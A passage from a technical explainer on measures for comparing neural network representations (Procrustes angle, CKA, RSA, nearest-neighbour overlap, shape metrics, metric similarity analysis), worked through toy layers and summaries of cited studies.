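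$$\theta = \arccos \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F} = \arccos\frac{43}{5 \times 9.85} = 0.51 \text{ radians}$$

That is about 29 degrees. The angle between equivalent layers is 0, and the angle between layers with nothing in common is a right angle, 1.57 radians. Once the activations are centred and scaled, the angle stays the same if a layer's original activations are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly scaled.

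### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks in 2019, although statisticians already had the same quantity under other names. The linear version has four steps:

1. Centre both activation matrices.
2. In each layer, calculate the dot product between every pair of inputs. This gives two Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$.
3. Multiply each entry of *K* by the matching entry of *L* and add up the results.
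4. Divide by the Frobenius norms of the two matrices, so that a perfect match scores 1.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. The cat's rows in the two matrices are:

| Dot product of the cat with | Layer A | Layer C |
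|---|---|---|
| cat | 6.25 | 24.25 |
| dog | 1.75 | −16.25 |
| truck | −1.75 | 16.25 |
| bus | −6.25 | −24.25 |

Multiplying across and adding gives 151.56 − 28.44 − 28.44 + 151.56 = 246.25 (the terms are shown rounded). The other three inputs have the same four values in a different order, so the total is 4 × 246.25 = 985. The squared entries sum to 337 for A and 6,817 for C, so CKA is 985/√(337 × 6817) = 0.65. A and B have identical Gram matrices, so their CKA is 1.

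The right-hand formula gives the same total from the units, as 27² + 16² = 985. It needs less computation when a layer has fewer units than there are inputs.

Linear CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, but redundant units can change it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that scaling or duplicating units changes how much weight CKA gives to the directions they represent. A layer with nine copies of A's first unit and one copy of its second has exactly the same Gram matrix as layer C. It therefore scores 0.65 against A, even though its eight extra units contain nothing new.

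### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates the entries of the two layers' dissimilarity matrices. For a vector distance *d*, the formula is

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\big(d(x_i, x_j),\; d(y_i, y_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

*ReSi* (2024) describes this as an inner comparison between vectors followed by an outer comparison between matrices, with a free choice at each stage. With Euclidean distance inside and Pearson correlation outside, the calculation for A and C is:

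| Pairs | Distance in A | Minus mean (4) | Distance in C | Minus mean (7.62) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog, truck–bus | 3 | −1 | 9 | 1.38 | −1.38 |
| cat–truck, dog–bus | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3.62 | 0 |
| cat–bus, dog–truck | 5 | 1 | 9.85 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

Each row stands for two pairs, so the products add up to 2 × 0.85 = 1.70. The squared deviations add up to 4 for A and 39.95 for C, so the correlation is 1.70/√(4 × 39.95) = 0.13. The cat and the dog are closer than average in A but farther apart than average in C, which nearly cancels the agreement on the rectangle's diagonals. Every distance is the same in A and B, so their correlation is 1.

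Changing the outer comparison to a rank correlation raises the score for A and C from 0.13 to 0.50. With only three distinct distances, swapping two of them changes the score a lot. The choice of outer comparison usually matters less on real data. In a study of brain activity during scene perception, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), rank-based and Pearson-based measures of the alignment of brain regions correlated at 0.99.

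The inner choice can change the verdict completely. These are the Pearson scores for A and C with four different vector distances:

| Vector distance | RSA score for A and C |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.13 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.26 |
| City-block | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 |

The layers are the same in every row. Mahalanobis distance removes the stretch before RSA computes the correlation, so RSA, like CCA, cannot detect it. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as showing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises, but what counts as emphasis depends on the vector distance used.

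The vector distance also determines which transformations leave RSA scores unchanged. Rotations never change the scores under Euclidean distance, but they can under the distance Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally chose, one minus the correlation between two patterns. Computing the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units, which a rotation can change. For example, rotating the dog's vector (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), which has the same value for both units, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined.

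### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual *k*-nearest neighbours uses even less of the distances. For each input, it finds the *k* closest other inputs in each layer and counts how many appear in both lists. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists for input *i*, the score is the average share in common:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With Euclidean distance, the score is unaffected by rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling and any other change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours the same. A and B score 1 for every *k*. A and C score 0 at *k* = 1, because all four inputs change their nearest neighbour, but 1 at *k* = 2, because each input's two nearest neighbours are still those at the adjacent corners of the rectangle. In real data sets, which have many more inputs, the score changes more gradually with *k*, but a result should still be reported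 with its *k* and a baseline for the neighbours that unrelated layers share by chance.

Cain's experiments use a variant that Klabunde and colleagues call *k*-NN Jaccard similarity. It divides by the number of distinct neighbours instead of by *k*, so it gives a lower score for the same partial overlap.

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which it credits to a 2024 paper by Huh and co-authors. CKNNA adds up the same products as CKA, but only for pairs of inputs that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both layers. With *k* = 2, the pairs that qualify in A and C are the four sides of the rectangle. Each pair's dot product has opposite signs in the two layers, so CKNNA is −1, its lowest possible value, even though the mutual nearest neighbours score is perfect.

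### Why the scores disagree

| Score | A and B | A and C | Does it ignore an uneven stretch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Linear regression, either direction | 1 | 1 | only in the predicting layer |
| Procrustes angle (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.51 | no |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.65 | no |
| RSA, Euclidean and Pearson | 1 | 0.13 | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
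| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 2 | 1 | 1 | no |

Invariance explains why CCA can't separate A from C, but not the rest of the table, because Procrustes, CKA and RSA as used here are all unchanged by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. A score's invariances determine which layers must match perfectly, but not how far the score should drop when layers don't match.

The drop depends on how much each direction counts. A and C have the same main directions, so in this example CKA is just the cosine between their lists of squared activations, (9, 16) and (81, 16). The Procrustes angle comes from the square roots, (3, 4) and (9, 4), whose cosine is 0.87. CCA treats both lists as (1, 1). In general, Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with every direction weighted by its variance:

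$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal patterns of variation across the inputs in *X* and *Y*, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the amounts of variation along them. Removing the weights from the numerator and dividing by *p* gives the mean squared CCA score.

Because of these weights, a few strong directions can dominate CKA. When the scene perception study replaced RSA with CKA, the two sets of results still correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA gave higher alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower alignment in early visual areas. The study attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

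RSA is even lower for A and C because a correlation measures only whether distances are above or below average together. Unlike CKA, RSA can also be negative. The two scores are on different scales, so it makes little sense to compare an RSA score of 0.13 directly with a CKA score of 0.65.

### How vector distances determine the comparison

CKA starts from dot products and RSA from distances, but for centred activations each can be calculated from the other. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* follows from the kernel formula that Jäkel and colleagues used, with dot products as the kernel:

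$$d_{ij}^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

To go back, let $r_i$ be the mean squared distance from input *i* to all the inputs, including itself, and let *g* be the mean of the whole table:

$$K_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij}^2 - r_i - r_j + g\right)$$

For the cat and the dog in layer A, $d^2$ is 9 and the three means are all 12.5, so the dot product is −½(9 − 12.5) = 1.75, as in the table above.

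Two layers with the same Euclidean distances have the same centred Gram matrix. Two centred sets of points with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from silent units. So if two Euclidean dissimilarity matrices are identical, linear CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

A CKA score of 1 means only that the pairwise distances in the two layers are proportional, not necessarily equal. For example, doubling every activation in A doubles all the distances, but CKA between the old and new versions is still 1.

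A perfect RSA correlation guarantees even less about how similar two layers are. Suppose three inputs lie on a straight line in one layer, with pairwise distances 1, 2 and 3, and form a right-angled triangle in another, where the corresponding distances are 3, 4 and 5. Each distance is 2 larger in the second layer, so the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although no rotation or scaling turns a line into a triangle. Linear CKA for the same two layers is 0.96.

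Procrustes distance can also be calculated from the distances between activation vectors, although it is defined by rotating one layer's units to fit the other's. Harvey and colleagues show that it equals the Bures distance, originally from quantum information theory, between the two layers' Gram matrices, so it can be calculated without finding the rotation. More generally, any score that ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and silent units depends only on the Euclidean distances between the inputs' activation vectors in each layer.

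CCA can also be computed from the distances between inputs within each layer, but it discards part of the information in them. Kornblith and colleagues show that mean squared CCA is linear CKA applied to whitened layers, apart from a correction for unequal widths. Euclidean distance after whitening is Mahalanobis distance, so choosing between CKA and CCA is much like choosing between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance for two inputs.

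### When RSA and CKA are the same

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that centring the dissimilarity matrices turns RSA into CKA. Centring subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean from a matrix, then adds back the overall mean. If the distances are squared Euclidean, the result is exactly −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The cosine between two such matrices is then linear CKA, because the factors of −2 cancel.

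The cat's squared distances in A are 0, 9, 16 and 25. Subtracting 12.5 from each gives −12.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 12.5, which are −2 times the dot products 6.25, 1.75, −1.75 and −6.25.

Published RSA and CKA scores are not interchangeable, because the equivalence holds only with squared distances, centring and cosine similarity. Williams sets aside versions that use rank correlation because they are hard to analyse. For A and C, RSA on squared distances gave 0.26, still well below CKA's 0.65. The whole gap arises because CKA includes the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, and RSA normally leaves them out. These entries agree automatically, since every input is at distance zero from itself in every layer.

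Klabunde and colleagues report that recent work recommends a debiased version of CKA, especially when there are fewer inputs than units. This version corrects for the diagonal and gives 0.26 for A and C, the same as RSA on squared distances.

Williams also gives an example in which leaving out the centring inflates the score. In a similar example, three inputs lie on a line, at 1, −1 and 0 in one layer and at 1, 1 and −2 in another. The squared distances between them are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Linear CKA is 0 because the two patterns are uncorrelated. The cosine between the uncentred squared distances is 1/3; it could be zero only if every pair of inputs had zero distance in at least one layer. The Pearson correlation between the squared distances is −1. All three numbers are correct, and a paper could report either the cosine or the Pearson correlation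 as "RSA". Williams leans towards centring but thinks the question needs more study.

CKA with a Gaussian kernel in place of dot products is similarly equivalent to centred RSA on distances that level off, like the distance with a ceiling that Jäkel and colleagues built from Shepard's law. A related score, *distance correlation*, centres ordinary Euclidean distances without squaring them. It gives 0.79 for A and C in the form that Khandait and Gerken (2026) use in *From Layers to Networks*. They also extend CKA and distance correlation to compare several layers of each network at once.

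### More units than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that scores like CCA can't distinguish between layers that are too wide. Their result applies to any score that stays the same under all invertible linear transformations of a layer's activations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, its score against a given second layer is the same as that of every other such layer of the same width, whatever the layers have learned.

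To prove this, first suppose the number of units equals the number of inputs. Then *X* and *Y* are square matrices with inverses, and $M = X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible matrix for which *XM* = *Y*. A permitted transformation turns *X* into *Y*, so the score can't distinguish them. If there are more units than inputs, adding suitable rows makes both matrices square and invertible, and the same argument applies.

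Centring the activations makes the problem appear with one fewer unit. With three inputs and two units, each layer's activation vectors are the corners of a triangle. An affine transformation can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers whose points don't fall on a line.

Real networks reach this limit. One of Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers starts with 96 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 98,304 numbers per image. CIFAR-10, the data set they used, has only 50,000 training images. CKA and Procrustes don't have this problem, because a rotation can't change a triangle's shape.

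### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also compared the scores on ten copies of a small convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

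| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression, both directions added | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the final division | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

The theorem does not fully explain CCA's failure here, because even the widest layers had 16,384 units, fewer than the 50,000 images. With that many units, though, CCA still has a lot of freedom to find weighted sums that correlate. The result without the final division suggests that much of CKA's success comes from ignoring overall scale.

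CKA can also show that a network is too deep. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a network eight times, more than half of the layers were almost the same as the last one by CKA. They checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

CKA has since become the standard choice in machine learning, according to The Transmitter. But its advantage largely disappeared in a second test in the same 2019 paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German, then used each score to match the 12 encoder sublayers between networks on 75,804 tokens. Every score was far more accurate than the 8 percent expected from guessing. Mean squared CCA matched sublayers correctly 88 to 95 percent of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations,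 and linear CKA did so 74 to 96 percent of the time. CCA was more accurate at three of the four places.

Linear CKA was more accurate than CCA right after a step that multiplies each unit by its own learned factor, the kind of stretch that turns A into C. Its accuracy rose from 79 percent before that step to 96 percent after it, while CCA stayed at 88 percent because it ignores such stretches. In these transformers, then, how much a layer stretched each unit helped identify the layer, even though the following weights could have undone the stretch.

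## Proper distances between representations, and networks as paths

Matching layers between two networks only requires ranking the candidates, which researchers can do with almost any similarity score. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of networks need more than a ranking. If the score is a proper metric, researchers can treat each layer as a point in a space of representations, then use standard methods to cluster the layers, map them or make predictions from their positions. Some metrics also define a shortest path between two layers, which researchers can use to describe the direction in which a representation is changing.

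Williams and colleagues argued for this approach in 2021. Earlier work had mostly compared a few networks at a time and often relied only on the order of the scores.

### Small steps that add up to too little

Subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a proper distance, as one more toy layer shows. Layer D is layer A with its first axis stretched by a factor of 1.5, so its rectangle is 4.5 wide and 4 high, while A's is 3 wide and C's is 9 wide.

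| Pair | CKA | 1 − CKA | Arccosine of CKA (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.39 |
| D and C | 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

Measured by 1 − CKA, the path from A to C through D has length 0.185, about half the direct distance of 0.350, so the triangle inequality fails. This happens because one minus the cosine of a small angle is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. Splitting the change from A to C into 100 equal steps would reduce the total to about 0.004. The angles themselves satisfy the triangle inequality, as the last column shows.

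Tversky's evidence against the triangle inequality came from people's judgements of items, but here the violations come from the formula used to compare layers. Williams and colleagues measured how often they occur in real data, using one minus the cosine of the Procrustes angle as the distance. Of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, 17 violated the inequality, meaning that a route through some third region was shorter than the direct distance. Of 100,000 random pairs of image classifiers, compared at their first layer, 10,128 violated it. With RSA using a rank correlation, 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs did.

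Taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is closer, so it doesn't affect methods that use only the order of the distances. It does affect methods that add or average them. When Williams and colleagues grouped the brain regions into a tree with each version of the distance, the two trees were only about 85 percent similar.

### Angular CKA and the shape distance

*Angular CKA* is the arccosine of CKA:

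$$d(X,Y) = \arccos\big(\text{CKA}(X,Y)\big)$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, and angular CKA is the angle, obtained by taking the arccosine. Scaling every centred Gram matrix to length 1 makes each representation a point on a sphere, in a space with one axis for each matrix entry. Angular CKA is then the length of the shortest arc between two points on that sphere. It can't exceed a right angle (π/2 radians) because linear CKA is never negative.

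The *shape distance* is the Procrustes angle, which is 0.51 radians for A and C. The name comes from a branch of statistics that defines an object's shape as what remains after ignoring its position, size and orientation.

The triangle inequality is less obvious for the shape distance, because each pair of layers has its own best rotation. A proof in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2021 paper uses a third layer, Z. Rotating Y to best fit Z, then applying the rotation that best fits Z to X, turns Y towards X. The remaining angle is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Using the best direct rotation from Y to X instead cannot make this angle larger.

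The proof requires that combining or reversing permitted transformations gives another permitted transformation, and that applying the same one to two layers leaves the distance between them unchanged. Permutations and rotations meet both conditions, but stretches usually change the distance. Whitening both layers and then finding the best rotation still gives a metric that is unaffected by stretches. This metric is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation. Williams and colleagues also define a range of metrics that use partial whitening.

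Williams and colleagues designed another version for convolutional layers, which produce a grid of positions with several channels at each. Flattening the grid into one long row allows a rotation to mix any position with any other. The distance then stays at zero if the positions are scrambled in the same way for every image, even though scrambling destroys the spatial pattern. The convolutional version rotates only the channels, in the same way at every position. It also needs fewer images. The distance between flattened layers was still rising after all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had been used, because a more flexible alignment can fit a small sample too closely.

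### Surveys of brain regions and architectures

The brain data came from the Allen Institute, which had recorded neurons in mice watching natural films. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions over the 1,600 frames of a two-minute clip, then used multidimensional scaling to give each region a position in a Euclidean space. About 20 dimensions were enough to keep 95 percent of the distances accurate to within roughly 5 percent. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a picture, distorted the distances badly.

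The map matched the anatomy. Cortical regions lay apart from subcortical regions, and the layers of the primary visual cortex lay close together. A regression could also predict a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy from its position on the map.

For artificial networks, they analysed 2,000 of the 423,624 image-classifier architectures in NAS-Bench-101, each at five depths. Networks that were close together at one depth tended to be close at the others. Positions on the map predicted a network's test accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer. This is surprising because the first layer has the same design in every network, so its differences must come from training signals passed back from later layers.

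These results show that positions in the space are informative about anatomy and accuracy. They are weaker evidence that a proper metric was needed, particularly for the brain data, where the simpler formula violated the triangle inequality for under 2 percent of pairs.

### The shortest path between two layers

A *geodesic* is a shortest path within a space. On a sphere it is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-distance flight. For angular CKA, the geodesic from A to C passes through rectangles of steadily increasing width. D lies on this path, so the distances 0.39 and 0.47 add up to 0.86.

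The midpoint depends on the metric. The rectangle halfway between A and C is 4.70 wide by angular CKA and 5.02 wide by shape distance. Nothing in the activations determines which is the true halfway point.

Geodesics also have directions, so two that leave the same point form an angle. He, Williams and Harvey, whose study of training appears below, calculate this angle for the shape distance. They rotate both end points to fit the starting point, then compare the directions of the two arcs at that starting point.

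### Layers as steps towards the answer

Lange and colleagues used these tools to follow individual networks from input to output. They treated the input images as one point and the correct labels as another, with the layers as points in between. Each label was a row of zeros with a 1 in the column for the right class. They trained VGG classifiers and ResNets of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds for each. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add something to their input, and they counted each block as one step.

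They ran 1,000 test images through each network and calculated distances with both angular CKA and the shape distance. For CKA, they left out the diagonals of the Gram matrices to reduce bias. They then measured four things:

- **Step length** is the distance from one block's output to the next.
- **Interior angle** is the angle at a layer between the geodesic back to the previous layer and the one on to the next. An angle of 180 degrees means the path continues straight ahead.
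- **Progress** is the part of a step that lies along the geodesic to the labels.
- **Deviation** is the part at right angles to that geodesic.

A block that only rotates or uniformly scales its input has a step length of zero. In the toy case, a network whose layers were A, D and C would have an interior angle of 180 degrees at D.

The trained networks approached the labels gradually, but they moved away from the shortest path before returning to it. On a two-dimensional map, networks of different architectures followed nearly the same route. To test whether any image classifier would do the same, Lange and colleagues trained other networks on TinyImageNet, a different set of photographs, and showed them the same CIFAR-10 images. The two groups of paths started together and then diverged. The shared route therefore depends at least partly on the task, although a two-dimensional map may hide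 many differences between architectures.

Steps were generally longer after training than before, especially in shallower networks. Larger weights can't explain this, because both metrics ignore overall scale. Steps were shorter on average in deeper networks, as Lange and colleagues had expected, but even the deepest networks had a few blocks whose steps were about as long as the longest in shallow networks.

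Lange and colleagues had also expected training to straighten the paths, but it did not. Trained networks mostly turned at angles just above 90 degrees. Right angles alone would not be surprising, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. But in shallow and wide networks, training bent the paths more sharply. They found this puzzling because they expected gradient descent to push every layer towards the labels. The result also conflicts with a 2020 theory in which each block of a residual network takes a small step towards the same goal.

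Adding blocks reduced both progress and deviation per step, almost in proportion to the depth. Wider ResNets made more progress per step and deviated less.

### Why the paths are indirect

Lange and colleagues suggest three explanations for why networks take indirect paths. The paths may be short under some other metric. The networks may be inefficient, which one could test by penalising long paths during training and checking whether accuracy improves. Or the architecture may prevent them from taking the direct path. This must be at least partly true, because the space of representations generally has more dimensions than a block has adjustable weights, so a block can't move the representation in most directions. This limit would also explain why wider networks, which have more weights per block, deviate less from the direct path.

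Another metric might still give a different result. The paths were indirect under both angular CKA and the shape distance, but these metrics ignore the same transformations and can both be calculated from the same vector distances, so their agreement is not strong independent evidence.

Lange and colleagues wanted a distance that reflects the complexity of the computation needed to turn one representation into another, but they acknowledge that the distances they used may not do this. For example, the step from A to C only triples the activation of one unit, which is a very simple computation. Yet the angular CKA distance between A and C is 0.86 radians, more than half the maximum.

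A measure of complexity would probably not be a metric, because a metric gives the same distance in both directions. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard, so the distance from the primes to the product should be smaller than the distance back. Angular CKA and the shape distance are both symmetric, so a long path under either one does not show that a network is doing more computation than it needs to.

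### Following a change in training

The points on a path can also be the same layer in a series of networks. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) studies how a layer changes as *data augmentation* gets stronger. Data augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by rotating or cropping them or adding noise.

Augmentation is supposed to make a network respond similarly to altered versions of one image. This goal implies little about how the network arranges unaltered images, so He and colleagues compared responses to 10,000 unaltered test images from CIFAR-10. They trained a series of ResNet-18 classifiers from the same random seed, each with a different amount of noise. The networks lay along a smooth curve in shape distance, ordered by noise level. When the noise covered only a square patch, the networks formed an orderly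 surface as noise strength and patch size varied.

This order disappeared when they skipped the rotation and compared the activations unit by unit. The networks had the same architecture and starting weights, which should be close to the best possible conditions for subtracting one layer from another, but their units still did not stay matched well enough for the subtraction to show the order.

After aligning the layers, He and colleagues could also predict a held-out network's noise level and patch size, using a regression on its activations.

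A distance in radians is hard to interpret on its own, so they compared the effect of augmentation with that of changing the random seed. In both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, weak augmentation moved the second-to-last layer about as far as a new seed did, and strong augmentation moved it farther. The comparison used only three seeds.

The directions may also have a practical use. He and colleagues report that combining the predictions of networks trained with two kinds of augmentation brought a larger improvement when the augmentations moved the representation in more divergent directions. The shape distance also shows which images moved most between two networks, because each image keeps a matching position after the rotation. Angular CKA does not provide these positions directly, because it reduces each layer to a table of dot products.

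### A flat sheet and a rolled sheet

Every distance so far is built from straight-line distances between activation vectors. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) argues that this approach measures how the surface formed by the inputs' activations sits in activation space, but ignores distances along the surface itself.

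Suppose the inputs vary in only two ways, such as an object's position and its size, so that two coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1 identify each input. One layer lays the inputs out as a flat sheet, and another rolls the same sheet into a tube that wraps around *k* times:

$$\text{flat: } (k\pi x_1,\; x_2,\; 0) \qquad \text{rolled: } (\cos k\pi x_1,\; \sin k\pi x_1,\; x_2)$$

Rolling paper does not stretch it, so an ant walking between two inputs along the surface would cover the same distance in both layers. Straight lines through the tube are much shorter. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino calculate the Procrustes mismatch between the sheets exactly, and the corresponding shape distance is

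$$\theta = \arccos \frac{2}{\sqrt{k^2\pi^2 + 1}}$$

The shape distance is 0.92 radians for one turn and 1.44 for five, and it approaches its maximum of 1.57 as the number of turns grows. Two layers can therefore be almost as far apart as possible in shape distance even when all the distances along their surfaces are identical.

The Procrustes distance can also stay near zero when distances along the surface change. For example, very fine ripples within a flat sheet hardly move any point, but they can greatly stretch some small regions and compress others.

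The examples show that the two kinds of geometry differ, but not that distances along the surface are always the better guide to a computation, because where the sheet sits in activation space also affects what the next layer can easily compute. In the tube with five turns, five different inputs share each activation vector, so no later layer can tell them apart. In the flat sheet every input has its own vector, yet a comparison based only on distances along the surface treats the two layers as identical. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that a spiral would avoid the overlap. But a later unit that applies a single threshold to a weighted sum of activations could separate the left half of the flat sheet from the right half, and generally could not separate the same halves of the spiral.

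### How metric similarity analysis works

The method that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose, *metric similarity analysis* (MSA), compares how two networks stretch the same surface of inputs. It has four steps:

1. Describe the inputs by a few coordinates, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ above.
2. At each input, calculate the Jacobian *J*, which gives the rate at which every activation in the layer changes with each coordinate. The matrix $G = J^\top J$ then gives the length in the layer of any small change in the input.
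3. Compare the two networks' matrices, *G* and *G′*, at that input. Find the direction in which the first network stretches the surface most relative to the second, and the direction in which it does so least. The squared stretches are the largest and smallest values of λ that solve $Gv = \lambda G'v$.
4. Calculate $1 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$ at each input and average the result over the surface.

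*G* is a pullback metric, like the one that measures changes in activation by their effect on the output. But *G* measures changes in the input by how far they move the layer's activations in Euclidean distance.

This measure can be applied to the toy layers if inputs fill the whole rectangle instead of just its corners. Going from A to C triples lengths in one direction and leaves them unchanged in the other, so the two values of λ are 9 and 1. The distance is 1 − √(1/9) ≈ 0.67 at every point, so the average is the same. The distance between A and B is 0 because a rotation doesn't change lengths. It is also 0 between the flat and rolled sheets.

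Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change its MSA distance from other representations. Neither does scaling that varies from one input to the next, as long as the layer stretches every direction equally at each input. If the inputs vary along only one line, there is only one direction to stretch, so the distance is always zero.

The distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it does not add up along a path. The distance from A to D is 0.33 and from D to C is 0.50, which makes 0.83, while the direct distance from A to C is 0.67. Taking smaller steps increases the total further, up to about 1.10. MSA in this form therefore lacks the rectifiability that Lange and colleagues require for treating a network as a path. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino allow other distances in the third step, and one of them, the logarithm of $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, does add up for A,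 D and C.

Some older scores respond to distances along the surface. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel depends only on the two networks' *G* matrices when the inputs are dense enough. This is because a narrow kernel gives weight only to close neighbours, and a curved surface is nearly flat over short distances. But this version of CKA can give different kinds of change the same score. Doubling all lengths gives a similarity of 0.8 to the original, and so does doubling them in one direction while halving them in the other. Adjusting the kernel's width to each layer's scale would correct the score for uniform doubling but not for the other change.

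### The test on rich and lazy networks

Networks can solve the same task in different ways depending on the size of their starting weights. With small starting weights, training usually changes the hidden layer a lot and the network learns features suited to the task, which researchers call the *rich* regime. In the *lazy* regime, which results from large starting weights, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state and the network uses the features it already has.

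Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained rich and lazy networks to classify points on a two-dimensional surface, where the classes were equal slices of a disc. Each network had 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 tanh units. The starting weights had a scale of 0.1 for the rich networks and 10 for the lazy ones.

The hidden layers of rich and lazy networks were almost identical by the Procrustes measure, but by MSA they were less similar than those of two networks from the same regime with different seeds. The difference was largest near the boundaries between classes. The rich networks had stretched the surface there and gathered the inputs towards the middle of each class, while the lazy networks kept their initial irregular pattern.

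In a further test, they varied the regime, the number of classes (two or five) and the seed, and compared how each measure ordered the resulting pairs of networks. Three of the older measures, Procrustes, RSA and Gaussian CKA, put the pairs in the same order as MSA (a rank correlation of 1), but with much smaller gaps between them. The rank correlation with MSA was 0.80 for linear regression and 0.74 for CCA. MSA's larger gaps are still useful, since small gaps are easy to overlook or lose in noise, but this is a smaller advantage than detecting differences that the other measures miss.

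The starting weights may also account for part of the result, because they gave the two kinds of network different internal distances before training. Rich networks start with small weights, which keep tanh units in their nearly linear range and leave the surface almost undistorted. Large weights push many units close to their limits of −1 and 1, which distorts the surface at random.

A test on a memory task also supports MSA. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained a recurrent network and a state-space model to reproduce two angles after a delay. RSA rated the trained recurrent network as equally similar to the trained state-space model and to an untrained one, while MSA rated it as more similar to the trained model.

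### What the method needs

RSA and CKA need only a list of activation vectors, and the inputs can be few and unrelated. MSA also needs the network itself, or a good approximation of it, to calculate how activations change between inputs. To apply MSA to brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model to the data, which typically requires densely spaced stimuli.

MSA also needs a surface of inputs with known coordinates, which a set of photographs does not provide. For ResNet-18, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used an image generator to blend three pictures into a continuous two-dimensional surface. Using MSA on that surface, they found that the geometry changed progressively from layer to layer. Another three pictures would define a different surface, and the distances between layers could be different on it.

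## Comparing one input's vector across layers or models

A researcher might want to know how much layer 12 changes the vector for a word in a particular sentence, or whether two models map the same photograph to corresponding places. These comparisons involve one input and two layers or models. A vector distance needs two inputs in one layer, and a representation distance needs many inputs, so neither applies. If the two vectors have the same axes, the researcher can compare them by subtracting one from the other or measuring the angle between them.

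### When two vectors already share their axes

In a transformer, successive layers share axes because the residual stream is a running sum. If $x^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector on entering layer ℓ, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes from it, then

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})$$

Each coordinate of the residual stream after a layer equals the same coordinate before it plus whatever the layer added. Subtracting the earlier vector from the later one therefore gives the layer's contribution. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the size of this difference, because each layer adds to the existing vector, so the same rotation has to apply at every layer. The units inside one layer don't have this connection to the units inside the next, so subtracting their activations makes no sense.

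A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights, so the two models' axes match at first, but they may not stay matched during training. The axes did not stay matched in image classifiers that He, Williams and Harvey trained from one random seed, though those classifiers started from random weights rather than those of a trained model.

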